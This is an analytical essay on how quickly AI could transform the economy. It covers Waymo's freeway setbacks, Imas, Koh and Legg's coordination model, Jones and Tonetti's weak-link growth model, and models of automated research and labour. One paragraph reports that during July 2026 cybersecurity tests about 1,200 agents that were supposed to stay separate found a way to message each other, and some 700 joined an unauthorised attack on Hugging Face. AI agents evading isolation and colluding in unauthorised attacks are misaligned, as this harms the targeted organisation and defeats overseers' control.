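Driverless cars show how long the stages can take when a mistake could kill someone. In March 2004, the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, but driverless taxis were still years away.

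Google started its own project in 2009. Its engineers aimed to drive on freeways from the beginning, the project's co-head Dmitri Dolgov told Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo, which grew out of the project, introduced its driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2024. The public first rode in one on a freeway in November 2025, more than 21 years after the desert race. Even then, Waymo offered freeway trips only to some riders, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*.

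Waymo's freeway service lasted a year, with an interruption. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended the service in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites, then recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

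Waymo has suspended its freeway rides but still runs on city streets, and only five of its 13 operating areas had freeway service before the suspension, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). But freeway service is valuable because passengers want to take the freeway to the airport, and Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, considers airport trips a large fraction of what the business could earn.

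Regulators imposed the ban because the cars kept making the same mistake in an unusual situation, with road workers nearby. Waymo said that its cars hit nothing in the construction zones and that nobody was hurt there. According to the company's own figures from 2025, its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. A system can therefore lose its permission to operate because of how it fails, even if it is better than people on average.

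It is debatable how much of this delay counts as slow adoption. For most of the two decades the cars weren't reliable enough to sell rides in, so the case is clearer evidence of the gap between a demonstration and a product than of customers or institutions holding back a finished technology. It is also a poor guide to office work, where people can throw away a chatbot's bad draft, though it seems more relevant to surgery, aviation or running a power grid.

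### Why AI could move faster

By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, 45 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, people adopted it faster than the personal computer or the internet, which is one reply to the historical argument. But at work, they adopted it only about as fast as the personal computer. IBM launched its PC in 1981, and US productivity growth picked up about fifteen years later, in the second half of the 1990s. The same interval after ChatGPT would end in the late 2030s.

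There are good reasons to expect a shorter delay with AI. A factory owner in 1910 had to buy electric motors and eventually a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers, internet connections and digital records that AI needs. AI companies do have to build data centres, but a law firm that wants to use a model can subscribe to one the same day. This removes the delay that came from waiting for old plants to wear out. Retraining people and redesigning jobs still takes time, and much of what firms spend on it is not recorded as investment in the statistics.

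Unlike electric motors, AI might also do some of the reorganising. It can write new procedures, train staff, and convert old software that firms have been afraid to change. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, points out that economic models of AI usually hold the structure of the firm fixed, although there are signs that firms adopting AI are already removing layers of management. Farach's model instead assumes that AI makes people's work easier to coordinate.

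This seems to me the strongest of the replies, because it applies to the slowest stage.

An AI agent can draft a hospital's new admissions procedure overnight, but doctors, insurers and regulators still have to accept it. Even after they do, people may continue to do some essential tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI's effects are arriving gradually and conclude that it resembles earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this conclusion doesn't follow, because the effects of a very different technology could also arrive gradually at first.

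### When AI agents can work together

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give a precise account of how a gradual start could turn abrupt. The three work at Google DeepMind, and their model separates two abilities. Competence is how well a person or an AI agent does a task such as coding or writing. Coordination is how well they work with others. In the paper's main example, a firm with m members produces, per member,

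L × e^(1.75·m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1),

where L is the competence of the team and c its average coordination. The middle term is the benefit of dividing up the work, which is large for the first few members and then levels off. The last term is the cost of meetings, handovers and misunderstandings, which keeps growing with the size of the firm as long as c is below 1. Output per member is highest at a size of

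m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1.

At a coordination of 0.75, the paper's value for human coders and writers, the best firm size is six members. The best size rises to about 11 at 0.85 and 57 at 0.97. At 1 or above, there is no best size because a larger firm always produces more per member. The formula for the best size doesn't include competence, so more skilful agents make a firm more productive without making it worth enlarging.

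Imas and colleagues then let AI improve in two ways, in an economy where an AI agent costs the same as the lowest wage people will accept. In the first, AI already coordinates well and its competence rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI gradually replaces its coders and writers, and it has replaced them all by the time competence reaches about 3.3.

In the second, competence stays at 4 and coordination improves from 0.80. All twelve coders and writers keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them at once. By the formula, that improvement raises the output of a team of AI agents by only 12 percent, from 12.2 per member to 13.7. But a six-person team of coders and writers produces 13.8 per member, so at almost exactly that point AI-only firms become the cheaper producers and every human-only firm closes. Someone following employment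 would have seen no warning. The job losses also come well before coordination reaches 1, the level beyond which a single giant firm can take over a large market.

The paper uses this distinction to explain why such capable models have had so little economic effect. The models match or beat people at many tasks but are still poor at working together. In one 2025 study it cites, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in another, adding agents reduced performance on planning tasks by 39 to 70 percent. Those results are old by the standards of the field, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

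One of the paper's examples is more ambiguous. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned work, but it was also a joint project by hundreds of agents with no human manager.

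Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios, not forecasts. All twelve jobs disappear suddenly partly because the example assumes that coders and writers are equally productive and have the same alternative to working. Real industries would cross the threshold at different times, so national employment would fall more smoothly than employment in any one industry. No one has used the paper's scale to measure how well real AI systems coordinate, so we can't tell how far they are from 0.85.

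If the model is broadly right, though, the electricity precedent is somewhat weaker evidence for slow adoption. Much of the delay in electrification came from the cost of converting existing factories, and a new firm staffed by AI agents has nothing to convert. It could compete as soon as it was cheaper, if customers were willing to buy from it and, in a business like Waymo's, a regulator let it operate.

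## The case that unautomated tasks hold back growth

A hospital that uses AI for its scans, admissions and paperwork still needs someone to sit overnight with a confused patient who has dementia. Charles Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti think that tasks like this will limit the rate of growth for decades.

### The weak-link model

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. Conversable Economist describes how the accident partly inspired a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which the most fragile part of a process limits the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat an entire economy this way. Their formula extends the earlier one for code and review to any number of tasks:

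Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the quantities of each task that people or machines complete. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is now written σ instead of ε, and Jones and Tonetti set it below one. If every task except one could be done in unlimited quantities, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

Within a task, people and machines can replace each other completely:

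Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × workers).

A welding robot can do all of a welder's work, but extra welding can't make up for a missing windscreen. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it at the same cost as a person, so the savings come only after the switch. If a bank replaces a clerk with software in the year when both cost $50,000, its costs that year don't change, but ten years later the software may cost a few thousand dollars, while a clerk's wage would have risen.

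Dominic Coey disputes this all-or-nothing picture of a task in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey points out that people often do a task jointly with AI, so better machines might also make workers faster at the tasks that hold everything else back. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include this effect. It assumes that people improve at their own tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. They ask how much better a college graduate of today would be than one of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and answer "probably not much". That comparison leaves out the kind of case Coey has in mind, such as a nurse with a better monitor. One could treat the monitoring as a separate, automated task, but then the result depends on how finely one divides up the nurse's job.

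Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model. These are AI systems that a country can accumulate through investment. Adding them changes less than it seems to, because a digital worker that can replace a person at a task already fits the second formula as a kind of machine. Digital workers would make a real difference if they could take over many of the remaining tasks at once, since Jones and Tonetti expect machines to take over those tasks gradually.

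### Why a fast-improving sector shrinks

When a product becomes much cheaper and people want only somewhat more of it, they spend less on it in total and more on things that haven't become cheaper. The fast-improving sector then becomes a smaller part of the economy, so its progress adds less to overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. It also raises the price of work whose productivity has barely improved. A barber cuts hair about as quickly as barbers did fifty years ago, but would leave for a factory or an office if the job still paid what it did then, so haircut prices have risen.

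Jones's main example is computing power, which has risen a hundred-million-fold since the 1970s while US growth has stayed at its usual 2 percent. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted a transformed economy. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent as prices kept dropping. They read the fall as a sign that σ is below one. It does point that way, but the fall is small. If σ were 0.5 and computers had gone on doing the same tasks, a hundredfold drop in their price would have cut a 4.3 percent share to less than half a percent. Either computers moved into many new tasks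 in the meantime, as the model allows, or σ is closer to one than Jones and Tonetti believe, and we can't tell which from the computer share.

Jones and Tonetti base their value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks on studies of how easily firms substitute between capital and labour. One review argues for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Firms in these studies could also respond by automating more tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is between fixed tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper bounds and use 0.3, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues measured in software production.

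The Baumol effect can benefit people whose work remains scarce. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans and the rest of their work has become more valuable. Uber drivers may fare worse, since AI could automate their whole job.

### What unlimited software would be worth

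The model gives a precise answer to an extreme question: how much richer would a country be if some of its tasks became free and unlimited? Divide all tasks into a group X that AI makes unlimited and the rest, R, and write

Y^ρ = a·X^ρ + b·R^ρ,

where a and b are fixed weights. In competitive markets, the share of total spending that goes to X, called s, equals the first term's share of the sum. The second term is therefore (1 − s)·Y^ρ.

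Now let X grow without limit. Because σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero and the first term disappears. What remains is

(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s)·(old Y)^ρ.

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

For software, s is 0.02. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). If σ is 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

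Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3 the formula gives 1.5^0.43 = 1.19, a gain of about 19 percent, which is less than ten years of ordinary growth. The gain is very sensitive to σ. It is 14 percent at σ = 0.25, 50 percent at 0.5 and 238 percent at 0.75. At σ = 1 it has no limit, because then no task is essential.

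### If the freed workers move

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. This amounts to assuming that the people who used to write software stop working and that the buildings and machines they used sit idle. Most of these people would presumably find other work, which changes the result a great deal.

A lawyer's job shows the difference that reallocating time makes. Suppose each case takes nine hours of document review and one hour of judgement, and neither can replace the other, so σ is zero. Once AI takes over the review, the lawyer still completes only one case every ten hours if judgement gets one of those hours, but completes ten if it gets all of them. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Dario Amodei making a similar point, that once AI has automated 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent.

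Jones and Tonetti don't work out this case for their two examples, but the arithmetic is short. Before the change, a fraction 1 − s of the country's workers and machines did the remaining tasks. If all the others can join them, the output of those tasks rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and total output rises by the same factor on top of the first gain. The exponent goes up by one:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

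For the third of GDP, 1.19 × 1.5 = 1.78, so the gain is 78 percent instead of 19.

| Tasks that become free, by share of spending | σ | New output ÷ old, if other tasks' output stays fixed | New output ÷ old, if workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| One half | 0.2 | 1.19 | 2.38 |
| 95 percent | 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |

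The third row corresponds to an example from Jones's essay that Conversable Economist reports, in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The fixed-output formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2. The 19 percent matches the figure for one third of GDP only by coincidence.

Reality lies between the two columns. A redundant programmer can retrain as an electrician, though perhaps not quickly or well, but a server can't rewire a house. Over twenty years, as new workers enter the labour market and firms replace their equipment, the right-hand column seems closer to reality. A gain of 78 percent spread over twenty years would add 2.9 percentage points a year to growth, more than doubling its historical rate over that period. Weak links still limit output in this case, but the economy could grow very quickly for a generation before reaching that limit.

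Jones and Tonetti's larger model lets workers move into the tasks that machines can't do, so their forecasts don't share the limitation of the 2 and 19 percent figures. People repeat those two figures most often, but on their own they make weak links look more restrictive than the full model does.

### How far simple addition goes wrong

If we apply Hulten's theorem and keep software's weight at 2 percent while software becomes 100 times cheaper, output rises by a factor of 100^0.02, or 9.6 percent. With a fixed σ and workers free to move, the factor is instead

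(1 − s + s·c^(1 − σ))^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where c is the new cost as a fraction of the old. At σ = 0.5 this comes to 1/(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1)² = 1.037, a gain of 3.7 percent. People use about ten times as much software as before, but at a hundredth of the price, so its share of spending falls from 2 percent to 0.2. Even free software would add only 4.1 percent, which means that the first hundredfold fall in cost has already brought nine-tenths of everything software can contribute.

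When software productivity only doubles, the formula gives 1.2 percent, close to the 1.4 percent from simple addition. The error from simple addition grows with the size of the sector and of the improvement. If tasks worth a third of GDP became 100 times cheaper, output would more than quadruple under a constant weight but rise by 74 percent at σ = 0.3.

Baqaee and Farhi proved the general result behind these examples, which is that the main correction to Hulten's sum depends on how a sector's share changes with its productivity. When buyers can't easily substitute, a sector's share shrinks as its productivity improves, so output rises by less than Hulten's sum predicts. If productivity falls, the share grows and the loss is larger than predicted. At σ = 0.5, software becoming 100 times more expensive would lower output by 28 percent, compared with 9 percent if its share stayed constant.

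Jones warns that although large benefits from AI require progress on nearly every link, someone could do great damage immediately by using AI to attack just one, such as the financial system.

### What automation contributed after 1950

To find out how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth in US private business into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

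The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus everything else unrelated to machines. From 1950 to 2023, TFP growth was roughly −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.2 percent a year. On this account, nearly all of that growth came from using machines that improved faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving, but firms can use them only for the third of tasks that were already automated. Tractors get better every year, for example, but people still do all the bookkeeping and spot welding. Because of the Baumol effect, capital's share of income falls almost to zero as the automated tasks become cheaper, compared with an actual share of 42 percent in 2023. Machines' rapid improvement then applies to only a tiny part of the economy, and 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears.

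In the same exercise for single industries, freezing automation in 1987 removes 57 percent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computers. Computers lose the least because their baseline growth was so high, at 9 percent a year. The shorter period also matters, since the loss builds up over time.

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed essential tasks for each sector, limited to those that existed in 1950 and that a person could do, and then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results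 and expected the numbers to change once they improved it.

Their checks for private business show how much depends on it:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most (points a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | none given |

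A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen. Automation comes out as the main source of growth at every value of σ in the table, except in the last column. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the baseline could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points, and the evidence would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. An error of that size seems quite possible when a language model has to judge how much of a task American firms had automated in 1957.

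The theory does have some support that doesn't depend on ChatGPT. Standard accounting for the same period implies that capital became 1 percent less effective each year, which is odd given how much machines improved. In the model, this can happen because firms spread their capital over more tasks as they automate, leaving less for each automated task even though the economy as a whole gains.

A harder problem is that the list includes only tasks that existed in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat later inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, as when a farmer tills the soil with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. This works well for farming, but it is less clear which 1950 task a video game or an MRI scan performs.

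### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, which make machines more productive and, much more slowly, people too. Better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting rise in output pays for more research. This loop speeds up growth, but the weak links limit how much.

The figures changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the paper. They released the latest version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, on November 23, 2026. In the March 29 version, they ran two simulations, both starting in 2020.

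The first assumes that machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did from 1950 to 2023. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been if growth had stayed at 2 percent, a gain equal to about six years of growth at that rate.

In the second simulation, machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the simulation shows that weak links can delay an explosion by about 40 years even under very favourable assumptions. The length of the delay matters more than the date, because the US economy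 has not been growing at more than 4 percent per person since 2020. If machines everywhere began to improve at this pace only now, the same 40 years would end in the late 2060s.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture. Later accounts often quote other numbers. In January, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent instead of 13. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February talk by the two economists, mentions a 75-year delay before explosive growth. By May, the faster simulation reached 13 percent growth in 2040 instead of 10. These revisions don't change the general picture, but they are large enough that a forecast from this model should be quoted with its date.

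Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. Growth explodes in both simulations if machines eventually do everything, but if people always do 3 percent of tasks, it speeds up and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the simulation based on historical patterns, the two outcomes are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so a long period of rising growth would not show whether an explosion was coming.

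Between these cases lies one where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Here the outcome turns on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of output.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. Firms have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which makes Φ roughly (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1. Jones and Tonetti's exact value is 0.95. In the computer industry, the automation rate was about 4 percent a year and Φ is about 2.

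The first simulation starts slowly, but its long-run growth rate is sensitive to the exact value of Φ because Φ is so close to 1. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, though it takes a very long time to get there. At 0.90, it would settle at 9 percent. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same formula would put Φ at 1.3, and growth would eventually explode even if historical patterns continued. The forecast for the next few decades is fairly robust, but we can't tell from past data what comes after.

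Coey's objection to the parameters is strongest here. In the model, research gets harder as ideas accumulate. After the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep up the same rate of progress. AI might change that by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. If it took only four times as much, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Coey concedes that the evidence for such a change is still mostly anecdotal, and that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building one.

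Coey also expects companies to aim their research at whichever tasks hold them back, because that research is the most profitable. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity on all tasks by fixed rules, so firms can't direct research at particular tasks. This is a real omission, but firms had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical data to which Jones and Tonetti fitted the model already reflect their efforts. The objection would shorten the forecast timeline only if AI made bottlenecks easier to relieve than they were in the past.

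### How long the last human tasks will last

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects their forecast. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be caring for patients with dementia, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergartens for at least several decades. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour.

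The first half of that argument is correct within the model. Growth explodes once the last human task is automated, and if robots arrived all at once, the past automation rate of about 2 percent of tasks a year would be a poor guide to the future. Most of Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2017, before the current generation of AI, so the data would be unlikely to show a break in the trend.

The claim about σ goes too far, though. The blogger expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030, and a low elasticity would make a shortage of energy matter just as much as a shortage of nurses. Removing people from production speeds up growth only as far as the next scarce input can expand. The argument also relies on AI's progress in tests of mental work and assumes that progress in physical work will follow. Robots that have learned delicate movements are some evidence for this, but robots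 must be cheaper than people and be built by the millions before they remove a weak link from national output.

There is also reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly, even if machines eventually do all of them. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models automation that depends on collecting data. In the cases where machines eventually take over every task, the share done by people falls at a slowing rate, following a power law. In a simple example, people do 10 percent of tasks after ten years, 5 percent after twenty and 2.5 percent after forty. If the share instead kept halving every ten years, it would reach 2.5 percent after thirty.

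Economists who take AI progress seriously still disagree about growth over the next decade or two. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas think that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they call growth above 10 percent within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which lies between Jones and Tonetti's two simulations for 2040. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economic future, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all weak links. He finished the essay before he went on leave from Stanford on June 30, 2026, to work for Anthropic.

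The other side accepts that weak links exist. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include them in the model of research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* and still get explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

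## The case for rapid transformation through automated research and labour

Fast progress in AI could spread to the rest of the economy in two ways. AI could do research, including research on AI itself, so that new ideas arrive faster in every industry. AI and robots could also do ordinary work, so that a country could build extra workers as it now builds extra machines. Many forecasts combine the two, but they have different requirements, so a country could automate much of its chemistry research and still be short of nurses, or fill its warehouses with robots without speeding up research.

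### Ideas that get harder to find

Engineers have doubled the efficiency of computer chips about every 18 months, but only by employing more and more researchers. Most fields have done worse. Economists describe the pattern with a formula in which A is the level of technology, R is research effort and ∝ means "is proportional to":

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ ÷ A^β.

The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and it is below one if researchers get in one another's way. The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, matters most. If research effort permanently rises by 1 percent, the level of technology is eventually r percent higher.

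Trammell and Korinek report that a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimates a value of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. A permanent tenfold rise in research effort would then multiply the level of technology by 10^(1/3), or a little more than two, after which growth would return to its old rate. Technology can keep growing only if research effort does too, and as long as researchers are human, this eventually requires a growing population.

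Automated researchers could remove that limit. Better technology makes the economy richer, so it can pay for more computers, which do more research and improve technology further. If production still needs people, this loop accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. If r is 1/3, automating all research would only raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, technology would grow by 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

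Growth could still accelerate dramatically before that long run arrives. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers, and the computing power of those chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research effort could therefore multiply for years before a shortage of people to build the chips held it back. In the meantime, the automated researchers might also learn to automate production, which would make a temporary acceleration permanent.

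Returns also differ widely between fields. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which implies an r of about 5 if chipmakers did not benefit from discoveries elsewhere. In AI software, the efficiency with which computing is turned into a given capability has roughly doubled each year, somewhat faster than the number of researchers has grown, so r appears to be above 1. The figure for the whole economy may also be too low for AI, because the average ability of researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas an AI company can run any number of copies of its best model. One study that corrects for this fall in ability puts r at 3/5.

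In software, the loop could run without any new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the case where AI does all the research and λ exceeds β. If the difference is 0.39, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and after about eight and a half doublings progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the first doubling took a year, the ninth would take six weeks, and all nine would take less than four years.

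The argument is weakest on the returns to research effort. Economists estimated these returns from decades in which effort grew fairly steadily, and nobody knows whether the estimates hold when effort multiplies within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measuring returns under such conditions as work still to be done.

### When sectors improve one another

Chip designers and AI software researchers benefit from each other's progress. A model with a single kind of research can't represent this, so Davidson and colleagues built one in which research in each sector can raise the productivity of research in others. They call these links an innovation network. It contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and hardware provide more AI labour, which further improves software and hardware. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some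 of the extra output pays for more computing and research.

A simplified version shows how the two loops add up. It assumes that the amount of AI labour depends on how much computing the economy buys, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. Suppose AI labour rises by 1 percent. If AI does a fraction f_S of the tasks in software research, effort there rises by f_S percent. Software eventually improves by f_S × r_S percent, where r_S is the percentage improvement from 1 percent more effort. Hardware improves in the same way, by f_H × r_H percent. AI's work in all other research raises general productivity by f_A × r_A percent. Firms then invest in more equipment, which brings the total rise in output from this research to f_A × r_A ÷ s percent, where s is labour's share of income. AI's direct work in production adds another f_Y percent to output once investment has caught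 up.

All four effects lead back to more AI labour. Growth is explosive if

f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/s + f_Y > 1.

For growth to explode, a 1 percent increase in AI labour must eventually lead to a further increase of more than 1 percent. The four researchers' column in World Commerce Review states the condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

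The returns quoted above make the condition concrete. Take 5 for hardware, 1/3 for general research, an assumed 1.2 for software and a labour share of 60 percent. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the left side is

1.2f + 5f + 0.56f + f ≈ 7.8f,

which passes 1 when f reaches 13 percent. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold from their full model. Their weights aren't identical, since automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much in their model as automating one in final production, compared with five times here.

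In the same equations, growth rises abruptly as f nears the threshold. It is (1 − f) ÷ (1 − 7.8f) times what it would be without AI.

| Share of tasks that AI does in every sector | Long-run growth as a multiple of growth without AI |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 |
| 7% | 2 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 12% | 13 |
| 13% | explosive |

In the full model, growth doubles at 8 percent instead of 7. These are long-run rates, though, and an economy can take a very long time to reach them. According to the column, many decades may pass before output takes off in an economy just above the threshold.

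In a different case, which produces the paper's best-known result, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues calibrate this simulation to trends in AI progress. The column describes two such trends: the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

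In the simplified condition, the left side for this case is about 1.5. Software contributes 1.2 of that and everything else 0.3, so the explosion depends mainly on the returns to software research. The 5 percent automation in other sectors still matters because it lowers the returns that software needs from 1 to about 0.7. Modest automation elsewhere can therefore sustain a feedback loop that would otherwise have faded, an effect that an analysis of software alone would miss.

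Both the 13 percent threshold and the six-year figure assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out weak links. The column calls the six-year figure a back-of-the-envelope calibration and accepts that bottlenecks matter. In a separate part of the analysis, Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite weak links, depending on how quickly AI takes over new tasks.

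An example shows why the speed of automation matters. Suppose AI and people each do half of the tasks in a research project, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and AI labour increases tenfold. The project's output rises by only 82 percent, because the human tasks hold it back. A further 1 percent of AI labour would then add just 0.09 percent to output, compared with 0.5 percent at the start. If AI now takes on half of the human tasks and people concentrate on the rest, output rises to more than four times its original level, and an extra 1 percent of AI labour adds 0.47 percent. The loop is then almost as strong as it was at the start, but it weakens again if AI labour outgrows the human tasks once more.

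AI therefore has to improve in two ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, to population growth. Gains in capability let AI do tasks that it couldn't do before. If only efficiency improves, people eventually limit progress because they still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Capability gains alone leave the number of automated researchers fixed, which can't sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find. The six-year result needs both kinds of gains to continue at high speed. In the history that Jones and Tonetti reconstruct, firms automated under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, so it contains no example of capability gains that fast.

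### Workers who can be manufactured

The second route works even if AI discovers nothing. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, starts from the fact that everyone can use the same idea at the same time. Doubling an economy's workers, machines and researchers would therefore more than double its output, because the extra workers and machines alone would double it and the extra researchers would also improve technology.

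Economic growth doesn't normally accelerate in this way because the supply of workers is limited. Economies can invest in more machines, but the number of people depends on how many children families have, and families in rich countries have few. Once AI and robots can do people's jobs, a country can use its output to build more of them, which increases output and lets it build still more.

For most of human history, more food led to more people, who produced more food and had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that population growth sped up in this way over about a million years. In their equations, robots restore the link between output and the number of workers, which broke when modern families stopped having more children as output grew.

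Their simplest case lets machines replace people completely in production:

Y = A·K + B·L,

where K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B how much each produces. Take machines worth $100 that produce $50 of goods a year. If their owners reinvest 30 percent of the output and 5 percent of the machines wear out, the stock grows by 15 − 5 = 10 percent a year, and so does output once machines do nearly all the work. Growth doesn't slow as machines accumulate, because each new one is a worker as well as a tool. If better designs raised yearly output to $100, growth would reach 25 percent, and steadily improving designs would make it rise year after year.

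Trammell and Korinek call the effect of automating production robust because it requires only that machines substitute well enough for people and that owners reinvest some of the output. It doesn't depend on a particular value for the returns to research. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, and could range from a small rise in growth to a growth explosion more extreme than any that automated production could cause alone.

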